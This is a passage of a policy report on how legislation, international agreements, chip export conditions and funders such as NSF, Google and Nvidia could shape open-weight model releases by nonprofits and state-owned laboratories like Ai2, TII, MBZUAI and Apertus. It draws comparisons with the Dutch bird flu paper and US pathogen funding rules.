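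The sponsors have mostly discussed companies. Representative Scott Franklin said the FRONTIER Act focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, refers to companies and "frontier labs" but does not mention nonprofits, universities or open weights. The sponsors can still change the definitions that will determine whether any of the proposals would cover a future Olmo or Marin model.

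If the FRONTIER Act measured a developer's size by revenue, as California does, it would put most nonprofits in a lower tier. Licensing under the MONITOR Act could work equally well for a charity and a company, because it applies before release, when the developer still controls the weights. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power could come too late for weights already online. Its liability rule might deter a well-funded university, but a nonprofit with few assets could not pay the damages from a major disaster.

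A law requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge, and a university or nonprofit would probably be the most sympathetic plaintiff. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online without the export licence the government required. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. Model weights are different because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything. The government could also argue that a particular model is dangerous. No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects weights.

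The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, because the government has also used export controls to take models offline. Hashim and colleagues likewise think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

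A nonprofit could take part in the voluntary framework, and giving officials 30 days with a model would do it little harm if the officials kept the model secure. It is less clear what would happen if the nonprofit refused. The government persuaded companies partly because it could interrupt their business, and Ai2 doesn't depend on a business. US export rules also generally exclude software and technology that is already public, so officials would have to act before the weights went online. The administration was still declining to release information about the framework in early November, The Information reported, so outsiders can't check whether it has approached any noncommercial developer.

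White House policy has also favoured open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for them and described the choice between an open and a closed release as fundamentally up to the developer. The plan came before the June order and the export-control action against Anthropic, and the administration's views on the most capable models have hardened since. But officials who wanted to stop Ai2 from releasing a model would be acting against a laboratory that the federal government helps fund partly because it publishes everything.

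## Treaties, declarations and chip deals as routes to state-owned developers

A government can instruct a laboratory it owns, so an agreement between governments could reach developers that no industry forum can. The government of Abu Dhabi, for example, could easily make TII follow an order that a foreign court would struggle to enforce. No government is known to have promised to hold back its own laboratories' models. The main international statements on AI since 2023 set no limits on what a state laboratory may publish, and several encourage open models. The United States has more leverage over Abu Dhabi through its exports of AI chips, but the conditions it has announced concern who gets the chips and where they end up, not what happens to the models trained on them.

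### How an agreement would reach a laboratory

Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do. If the UAE signed a binding agreement and TII then published a forbidden model, the UAE would have broken the agreement. A state is responsible for the actions of a university with its own legal identity only when the university exercises governmental powers or acts under the state's instructions or control. Negotiators could avoid this limit by having each government promise to prevent dangerous releases by every laboratory it owns, funds or hosts. Unlike the Seoul commitments, that wording would also cover laboratories founded later.

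Agreements are harder to enforce on a state-owned developer than on a private company, because the government that could force a company to keep its word owns the developer. Only other governments can apply pressure, and they need something to offer or withhold.

### What governments have agreed so far

Twenty-eight countries, including the UAE, Switzerland and China, took part in the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, as did the European Union. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) assigns a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to whoever develops frontier AI. But its plan for further work mentions transparency by "private actors" and, separately, better public-sector capability. The governments evidently saw themselves as testers and regulators rather than developers.

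The statement ministers agreed in Seoul the following May fits state laboratories better. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models" in their own countries. That includes free models, whoever owns the developer. The ministers also recognised that a model could pose a severe risk by helping non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons, and hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit in February 2025. The UAE and Switzerland joined this statement, but China did not.

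The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued in Paris, listed openness among its aims but set no thresholds. The UAE, Switzerland and China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. A year later, 90 countries, including all five, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) recommends open-source AI applications "where appropriate" and, on security, refers to "industry-led voluntary measures", which leaves out state laboratories. These statements have gained support as they have covered dangerous capabilities less.

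The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Countries outside Europe can join. Switzerland signed in March 2025, but the UAE and China have not. The convention requires governments to apply its rules to public authorities but gives them more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, suit companies best.

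However, the convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its exclusions are wide. It leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and does not apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use" unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Publishing a model's weights makes it available, so the research exclusion would probably stop applying to a model like Apertus once it is released. But a government can only prevent an open release beforehand, while the exclusion still applies. The convention also requires governments to consider banning certain uses of AI, not certain releases.

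Older weapons agreements may come closer to a binding limit. The UAE, Switzerland and China all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids its members from helping other states make such weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids all states from supporting non-state actors who try to make them. If a state institute knowingly published a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, other governments could argue that the state had broken the resolution. The state could reply that support means helping a particular person or group, not offering a general-purpose tool to everyone. No government is known to have tested this argument, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to help settle it.

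Ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to build a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. None of the three states that matter most here was among them. When the network first met, in November 2024, it reported a joint test of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. Open models are convenient to test because testers don't need the developer's permission, but if testers wait for the public download, they are too late to prevent the release.

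The United Nations includes nearly every country but has little power over developers. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a forum for discussion and does not make rules. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 counts open AI models among "digital public goods", and a state laboratory could cite this to defend its open models.

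| Instrument | UAE | Switzerland | China | What it means for releases by state laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Might apply to knowing help with a weapon; untested |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | General responsibility for safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Yes | Yes | No | Covers publicly available frontier models, without limits |
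| Seoul statement on safety science (2024) | No | No | No | Shared research and testing |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No | Signed | No | Covers public authorities, but mostly not before release |
| Paris statement (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Favours openness |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Favours open-source applications |

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

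On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI safety, the Manchester Compact. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes four principles. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be built for good purposes and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

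That last phrase is the closest the proposal comes to addressing open weights. Taken literally, it would rule out publishing any model that could do serious harm, since a developer can't choose who downloads it. But Burnham hasn't said he means this, and the announcement does not mention open models or state laboratories. The principles refer to "developers", which could include TII, but so far Burnham has made his requests to companies. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to call OpenAI's. The proposal could still change, as Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

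China and the EU are members of the G20, but the UAE and Switzerland are not. A host can invite guests, as several recent hosts have done with the UAE, so Britain could invite both countries if it wanted their laboratories covered.

Britain could also borrow a format from the American G20 presidency. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) has a blank space for the name of the organisation making the pledge, and its companion objectives (G20, 2026) invite support from educational and scientific bodies as well as companies. The pledge concerns training workers, not model releases. But a safety pledge with the same blank space would let a university or government institute sign for itself, whether or not its country belonged to the G20.

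Timing is also a problem. The G20's leaders won't meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If MBZUAI kept releasing models and stayed seven to ten months behind the frontier, it would have matched the best closed models of early 2027 by that meeting.

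The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley will take place in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Swiss priorities include wider participation, especially by developing countries, and better links between rules and science. Switzerland also funds Apertus, so it could open the summit by stating what its own public developers would refuse to release. It would give up little by doing so while Apertus is far behind the frontier, and other governments could copy the statement.

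### Who controls the institutes in Abu Dhabi

Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary general of TII's parent council, also advises the UAE's president. MBZUAI formally answers to a separate board of trustees, whose chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs the Abu Dhabi state investment fund Mubadala.

In practice a small group of officials connects them. In January 2024 Abu Dhabi created a council to set its policy on AI and advanced technology, and appointed Al Bannai and Al Mubarak to it. The chairman was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, who also chairs G42. The UAE's federal government, not Abu Dhabi, handles treaties, but the ruler of Abu Dhabi is the country's president. Very few people would therefore need to agree to restrict releases. The same people decided to fund open models, and other governments would have to persuade them that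 restraint was worth more.

### What the chip deals require

American chips are the best incentive available. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a technology partnership that included a planned five-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to stop others from diverting American technology. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

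A July 2026 rule replaced much of this case-by-case licensing. It lets UAE government agencies and certain approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Microsoft and OpenAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

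It is unclear how the approved list classifies TII and MBZUAI. The list has three parts, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026): government agencies, two UAE-based AI companies, and the subsidiaries of certain American cloud companies. The two institutes could therefore qualify only as government agencies. TII has a reasonable claim because it belongs to a government council, but MBZUAI's is weaker because the approval does not extend to organisations that merely receive government grants or contracts. MBZUAI could still apply for its own approval or licence, or rent computing power from an approved company, since American export rules have traditionally not treated such rentals as exports of the chips.

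The announced conditions concern security and diversion. Morgan Lewis refers to requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion under earlier authorisations. Exporters still need a licence when they know that a buyer will use the chips for certain purposes, such as making biological weapons, but these don't include training a general-purpose model. The rule's critics have also concentrated on where the chips go. Freifeld quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren citing reports that sensitive technology could reach China. Neither the rule's explanation of the changes nor the lawyers' summary mentions any limit on publishing a model trained on the chips. The full text of G42's earlier licences isn't public, so they could contain such a limit, but it would not obviously bind MBZUAI.

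The United States came closer to controlling weights directly in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have covered K2 Horizon. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

American officials could add a release condition. When a UAE company asks for approval, the Commerce Department considers US national security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance. It could ask a laboratory to submit its strongest models for testing, and to keep the weights private if they crossed an agreed threshold. But the July rule gave the department fewer chances to ask. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the change would end debate within the administration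 over licences for companies like G42. G42 and Core42 must apply again to keep their status if they haven't become American companies by 6 April 2027, which would give the department one more chance.

The terms may also change sooner. In November, Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that the US Commerce Department had completed another rule on AI exports.

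Chips already in the country limit what any new condition could achieve. Olmo 3's main run used about 1.4 million chip-hours for 1.1 × 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, K2 Horizon's 2.4 × 10^24 operations would take about 3 million. If the 35,000 chips authorised for G42 were no faster than the older ones Ai2 used, they could do that work in:

(3.0 × 10^6) / 35,000 ≈ 86 hours

That is less than four days, and the newer chips are considerably faster. Refusing further exports could not stop Abu Dhabi from training another model of that size. It could only limit how far the emirate's laboratories go beyond that size, so the threat works best on a government with large ambitions. Abu Dhabi's plans for data centres suggest that it has them.

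### Shanghai and Switzerland

China could probably instruct Shanghai AI Laboratory as easily as Abu Dhabi could instruct TII. The laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of institutions that represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes, so it could help write an agreement as well as follow one. But it would be a poor choice to check compliance, since it would be judging its own models.

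Chips are weaker leverage here. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, which in principle allows conditions. But China is building up its own chip industry to avoid depending on those exports. It would also want equal treatment, and is unlikely to restrict a state laboratory while American nonprofits and companies stay free to publish similar models. Restricting the Shanghai laboratory is therefore a matter for a general agreement between the two governments, not a side deal about one institute.

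Of the three, Switzerland is the most likely to join a treaty but the least able to enforce it by ordering its developers to comply. The Swiss government sets strategic goals for the two universities behind Apertus, and one of them, ETH Zurich, owns the supercomputer used to train the model. But the federal constitution guarantees freedom of research, and any restriction on it must have a legal basis, serve a public interest and be proportionate. If a treaty contained important new legal rules, 50,000 citizens could also demand a referendum on it.

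These protections would slow an agreement but not make it impossible. A narrow ban on publishing models that had failed a test of whether they help with biological weapons would be easier to defend as proportionate than a general power to approve releases. The Apertus team has also shown that it will follow outside rules without being ordered to.

Academic freedom has less legal force in Abu Dhabi, but it still matters for recruitment. MBZUAI competes for researchers who could work elsewhere, and its Institute of Foundation Models has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris. If the government suppressed a model for reasons MBZUAI's staff thought political, some might leave and take their knowledge with them. An agreed test published in advance would be less likely to drive them away than a sudden instruction.

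### Why governments may prefer open release

Governments often fund state developers partly to get open models. A small country gets more attention from a model anyone can download than from a closed one that is weaker than OpenAI's. MBZUAI presented K2 Horizon as the work of "national institutions", and its president, Eric Xing, called the UAE a country that had "decided to build AI rather than wait for it".

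Other governments could offer some of that prestige in another way. A laboratory can keep its weights and still announce a strong model, publish its results and offer free or paid access through its own servers. Britain has offered other countries the services of its AI Security Institute, and a favourable report from the institute might impress foreign customers. But this would suit a government that wants to look advanced better than one that wants independence. The idea of sovereign AI is that a country should not have to rely on models that someone else can switch off, and open weights also give that independence to the countries that download them.

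The United States, which has the most leverage over Abu Dhabi, also promotes open models. Since 2025, White House policy has encouraged American developers to release them, partly so that the world builds on American technology instead of Chinese. An open model trained in Abu Dhabi on American chips arguably serves the same purpose. Washington has also opposed international control of AI. When Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in November 2025, Deccan Herald reported that his call conflicted with the American position.

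The administration's action against Anthropic suggests that this could change quickly for the most dangerous models. If officials thought an open model from Abu Dhabi could break into American networks, they would probably care more about that than about its place in the competition with China. They could then raise the problem with a partner they already know, in talks that could also cover the valuable supply of chips.

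### Checking that a state keeps its promise

A promise not to publish a model is unusually easy to monitor, because anyone can see, without inspecting a data centre, when weights appear on Hugging Face. But by then it is too late to prevent the release. A useful agreement would need models to be tested before release by someone who doesn't work for the government that owns the laboratory.

Testing one finished model is a modest request compared with inspecting every large training run. The tester would need access for a few weeks, and could work on the developer's own machines so that the weights never left the country. The existing arrangements for chips would help only a little. The US Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against illegal shipments, but the officer can only find out whether a chip is where it should be, not what the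 model trained on it can do.

A government could also break such an agreement indirectly. It might move the project to a nonprofit that it didn't formally own, such as the Falcon Foundation, or let a former employee publish the weights and call it a leak. Other governments couldn't easily prove that the leak was deliberate. A rule that made each state responsible for weights trained with its money, whoever published them, would at least remove the incentive to disguise a release in these ways.

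### The Dutch bird flu paper

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of his paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. The concern was similar to the one about training recipes, since the papers explained how to make something few people could have made before.

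The Dutch government went further and told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to a foreign journal. H5N1 was on the control list of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. The EU had put that list into binding law, and the Netherlands applied the law to know-how as well as to the virus. Fouchier objected on grounds of academic freedom but applied for the licence. The government granted it in April 2012, after the American board had changed its mind about a revised version, and *Science* published the paper in June. In 2013 a Dutch court agreed that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015.

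An agreement on AI would have to take a similar route. Governments agreed on a list and turned it into national law, and one of them used that law to make a scientist at a public institution ask permission before publishing. This worked in a country with strong protection for research, without a new treaty or an international inspector. A government could use the same method for model weights if negotiators first agreed on which tested abilities to list.

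The case is much weaker as evidence that states will refuse permission. The Netherlands asked for a licence application and then approved it. Kawaoka's paper had appeared a month earlier without any equivalent American licence, so even close allies working from the same list treated similar research differently. Journals had also delayed both papers for months while governments argued, but a laboratory can upload a model in an afternoon.

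Membership is also a gap, since the Australia Group includes Switzerland but not the UAE or China. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only country in its new US export category outside the multilateral control regimes. The United States placed it in that category without requiring it to join one.

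## Case histories of funders and compute donors

Funders pay for an open model before it exists, so they could in principle make restraint a condition of the money. No funder is publicly known to have made a language-model developer hold back a model. Most funders and compute donors ask the open developers they support to publish their work. Funders probably have more influence over what these developers build than over what they release, and Ai2's recent history is the best-documented example.

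### Who has paid for Ai2

Paul Allen paid for Ai2 through his company, Vulcan, and his estate took over the funding after he died in 2018. GeekWire reports that Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. The fund launched publicly in August 2025.

In the same month, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for scientists, in a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). NSF is contributing $75 million. Nvidia is contributing $77 million, including chips and software. Four universities share in the project. According to GeekWire, Ai2 said it would use the funding mainly for computing power.

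If Ai2 spent the whole award on a single training run, at the same cost per operation as Olmo 3's main run, it could afford about:

(152 / 2.75) × 1.1 × 10^24 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below the American threshold of 10^26. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but Ai2 also has to pay for experiments and smaller models, so its largest run will probably be well below this figure. Even so, the award could pay for a much larger model than Olmo 3.

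### The departures to Microsoft

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the departure for about six months, so the talks began soon after the federal award and before Olmo 3 came out. Hilf said that Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep pace with the big companies was the best use of charitable money.

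Later that month, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi for its superintelligence team. Microsoft was also hiring Ai2's former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and two senior researchers: Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led the Olmo project, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led work on Molmo, Ai2's models for images and video.

GeekWire's unnamed sources said that changes in Ai2's funding had played a role. They said the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its general annual support with funding based on proposals from Ai2, and they expected the new process to favour practical applications over building open-source foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). All of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its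 broader strategy. This statement neither confirms nor rules out the reported change, since Ai2 could keep its mission while the fund paid for different projects.

The cost of large models is the only cause anyone at Ai2 gave on the record. The evidence for the funding change comes from anonymous sources, and the link between the change and the departures is partly GeekWire's own interpretation. Nathan Lambert, who left in June, wrote in Interconnects that "some changes were coming" after Olmo 3 and that he never got another big post-training project going, but he did not blame the fund. Microsoft had also hired researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had far more computing power than Ai2, so it might have attracted Ai2's staff even if the fund had changed nothing.

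The federal project continued after these researchers left. Hajishirzi kept her post at the University of Washington, and the project's web page, Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, lists her as a co-principal investigator at the university. The project's computing cluster, near Austin, was running by May. That month, Ai2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said the institute was committed to both open models and applied work, according to GeekWire.

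### What the small models of late 2026 suggest

On 30 November 2026, Ai2 began a week of four open releases with Olmicro, a family of small models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The next day it released a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that this agent set a record for open research agents on nine of ten tests. The agent and the largest Olmicro model are both far smaller than Olmo 3 32B, and the Olmicro model took about a twelfth as much computing to train as Olmo 3 32B.

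Ai2's models may have become smaller for reasons other than the fund's preference for applications. Ai2 says researchers had asked for small models that they could study on modest hardware. The federal project also isn't late, since in August 2025 Ai2 expected its first major model about 18 months in, or around February 2027.

There are also signs that Ai2 still plans to train large models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, an odd priority for an institute that had given them up. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead Olmo research, and Ai2 quotes him listing "scaled pretraining" among its plans. If a large model appears in the first half of 2027, the idea that the fund pushed Ai2 out of large models will look weak. A long delay would fit that idea, but the loss of senior staff could also cause one.

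Some new funding favours applications. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into an open-source tool for projecting climate change. This is evidence of Google's funding priorities but not of the Allen fund's.

Even if the fund steered Ai2 away from large models, it didn't ask Ai2 to withhold one. The effect on safety is also mixed. Microsoft has signed the Seoul commitments and Ai2 has not, so the researchers now at Microsoft work under a published safety framework. But they are helping one of the richest AI companies build more capable models, and their work is much less likely to be public.

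### The federal project pays for openness

The OMAI award encourages Ai2 to publish its models. NSF announced that the project would create "a fully open suite of advanced AI models", and presented it as part of the White House's plan for American open models to lead the world. If Ai2's researchers decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, they would have to explain to NSF why they weren't delivering what it had paid for.

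NSF's announcement doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities, though the award's full terms could include some. The award is a cooperative agreement, under which a federal agency stays substantially involved in the work, whereas with an ordinary grant it mostly waits for reports. The project also has scientific and technical advisory boards. Ai2 could therefore raise a worrying test result with NSF before publishing anything.

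Keeping the weights private would go against a long-standing federal policy. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of federally funded basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification when national security requires control. Classifying a language model would be a drastic step for a project meant to serve scientists across the country.

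NSF could instead ask for data filtering, which costs little and is compatible with full openness. A skilled person could undo its effects, but it would give NSF some protection without defeating the purpose of the award.

NSF's usual application process is unlikely to produce such a condition. NSF judges proposals on their intellectual merit and their "broader impacts", and applicants could discuss possible harms under the second criterion. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria mostly refer to public benefit and the needs of society, so applicants have little incentive to mention harms.

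### Terms attached to donated computing power

EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo and GPT-J through Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free use of Google's own AI chips. The same programme supported Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 and Marin's early models. Google expects researchers in the programme to share their work through papers, code or other means, and to follow its AI principles. A paper meets the first condition, so a developer could keep its weights private. The second could in theory rule out a dangerous release, but there is no public sign that Google has used it to stop one.

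EleutherAI's later donors had commercial reasons to want its models released. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022 and wanted an open model to offer its customers. Stability AI, which supplied computing power for Pythia, built its business on open models.

Public supercomputers have similar terms. French agencies gave the BLOOM project about €3 million worth of computing time on Jean Zay, a national supercomputer that academics can use for free if they publish their results. BLOOM's licence bans a list of harmful uses, but the volunteers who built the model chose those restrictions themselves.

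EuroHPC, which runs supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, also offers free computing time for open research, but only for civilian work. In 2024 it helped run a competition in which the four winning companies shared 8 million chip-hours. They had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A winner that built a dangerous model could therefore have met the terms by publishing its findings and withholding the weights.

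NSF leads a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing, data and models from government and companies. Its main track is for open research, and a separate track handles sensitive data such as medical records. The first call for proposals asked for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which influenced what researchers studied but didn't limit what they could release.

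| Funder or donor | Recipient | What it asks them to share | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Nvidia (OMAI) | Ai2 | A fully open suite of models | None announced |
| Google's TPU Research Cloud | EleutherAI, Marin and others | Research, in some form | Follow Google's AI principles |
| Jean Zay, France | BLOOM | Results | None specific to model release |
| EuroHPC competition (2024) | Four European companies | A model or findings | Civilian use |
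| National AI Research Resource pilot | US researchers | Open research, on the main track | None specific to model release |

Google and Nvidia have both signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks, but the commitments cover their own models, not models that other people train on chips the companies donate. Either company could require its larger beneficiaries to test a model against the company's thresholds before release. This would take little extra work, because the company would already have the tests and people who know how to run them.

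The main objection to letting a compute donor decide whether a model can be published is that it would give a company power over organisations that exist partly to be independent of companies. EleutherAI might reasonably refuse to let Google decide whether it could publish a model that competes with Google's. An outside tester such as the UK AI Security Institute could make the judgement instead, and the donor would require only that the test take place.

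### Nvidia's open-model funding after Jensen Huang

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Two days later, Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, called open models one of Huang's "founder-style bets" and predicted that his generous funding for them would "very likely dry up". Lambert knows this field well, but he runs a nonprofit that would benefit from such funding.

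Nvidia still has a commercial reason to support open models. As Lambert explains, they help prevent a few large AI companies from becoming its only important customers and then designing their own chips. On 1 December Nvidia announced Nemotron 4, a new family of open models, with the first due in early 2027. The announcement suggests that Nvidia's own open-model work will continue, although the company must have started developing these models before Huang left. It is not evidence that Nvidia will keep funding other developers.

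The two noncommercial projects most closely connected to Huang are safe for the moment. Ai2's cluster already runs on Nvidia's chips, although later payments or equipment could be less certain. The Huangs' foundation, which is separate from Nvidia, provided the computing for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, and pre-training ended a week before the resignation. Another Marin run of that size may depend on the couple's continued interest.

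Losing funding would slow open developers but would not make them more careful about what they release. Lambert thinks the leaders of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are the most likely to replace Huang as a champion of open models. All three companies have signed the Seoul commitments, so they too could extend their safety frameworks to the models they fund. They would also have more reason than Nvidia to worry about helping a competitor.

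### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The closest test of conditional funding for AI research took place at Stanford. University ethics boards in the United States mostly protect the people taking part in a study, and federal guidance tells them not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. Many boards therefore decline to review AI research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues created a panel called the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, and they describe it in *ESR* (2021).

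Researchers applying to a large AI grant programme at the university had to submit with their proposal a short statement of the most important risks to society, the principles they would use to reduce them, and how the research design applied those principles. The programme first chose on merit which proposals it wanted to fund. A panel from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science then reviewed the statements, and could raise new risks or suggest collaborators. Researchers got no money until they had completed the process.

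The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for at least one more round of discussion on all of the large grants and 29% of the seed grants. One of the problems it raised most often was dual use, the potential for research to be used for harm as well as good. In a follow-up survey, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

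These results suggest that a funder can make researchers consider risks without driving them away. They are weaker evidence that the review made projects safer, because researchers were describing its influence on their own work and no similar projects without a review were available for comparison. Some researchers may also have been reluctant to criticise a process attached to their funding. The panel could recommend against a grant, but the funding programme made the final decision.

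The timing would also be a problem for language models. Bernstein and colleagues deliberately reviewed projects early, before researchers had chosen their data and methods. That is a good time to discuss filtering the training data, but nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. A funder worried about release would need a second check after training, and could withhold part of the grant until the developer completed it.

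The EU, a much larger funder, has shown that routine reviews are practical. Every proposal in line for funding under Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014 to 2020, went through an ethics check. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants completed a checklist, outside experts screened proposals that needed it, and serious or complex cases could receive a deeper assessment. The checklist covered possible misuse of the research but was not designed for deciding whether someone could publish a model.

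### US funding rules for dangerous pathogens

Biology offers stronger evidence that funders can stop risky work. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them.

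The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposed experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Reviewers considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether there was a safer way to answer the question, and whether the researchers would communicate their results responsibly. They could recommend funding with conditions or no funding. Ron Fouchier, who wrote the Dutch bird flu paper, was one of the first to get approval, which shows that a funder can influence a foreign laboratory its country's laws don't cover.

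By early 2023, only three projects had gone through this review, possibly because few researchers proposed such work. But critics argued that the definition was too narrow and that NIH staff referred too few proposals. A funder's condition on AI models could fail in the same way if it covered only models that their own developers described as dangerous.

One NIH grant contained a condition much like a red line in an AI safety framework. The grant funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. It required EcoHealth to stop an experiment and tell NIH at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A government audit later found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively, and in January 2025 the health department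 barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The funder had a clear threshold and a severe penalty, but it relied on the recipient to report its own results and took years to act.

Other pathogen rules extended to research the government didn't fund. Under a 2014 policy on dual-use research, American institutions that received federal money for life sciences had to review any work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins, regardless of who funded it. NSF could likewise require Ai2 to test all of its most capable models, including any trained with the Allen fund's money. Otherwise, a developer could move a risky project to a donor that sets no conditions.

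Under a May 2025 executive order, grant recipients that broke its rules on dangerous research could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy for research without federal funding, which the grant rules could not reach. Most open AI models are also developed without federal funding. NIH dominates American funding for academic biology, while developers of AI models can turn to technology companies, foundations and foreign governments.

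### How easily a developer can change funders

Open developers have often moved from one supporter to another. EleutherAI used three companies' computing power in three years. Ai2 trained its first Olmo model partly on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, and now has a cluster in Texas. Marin has gone from free chips from Google to a donation from a private foundation. None appears to have moved to avoid a safety condition, but they probably could have.

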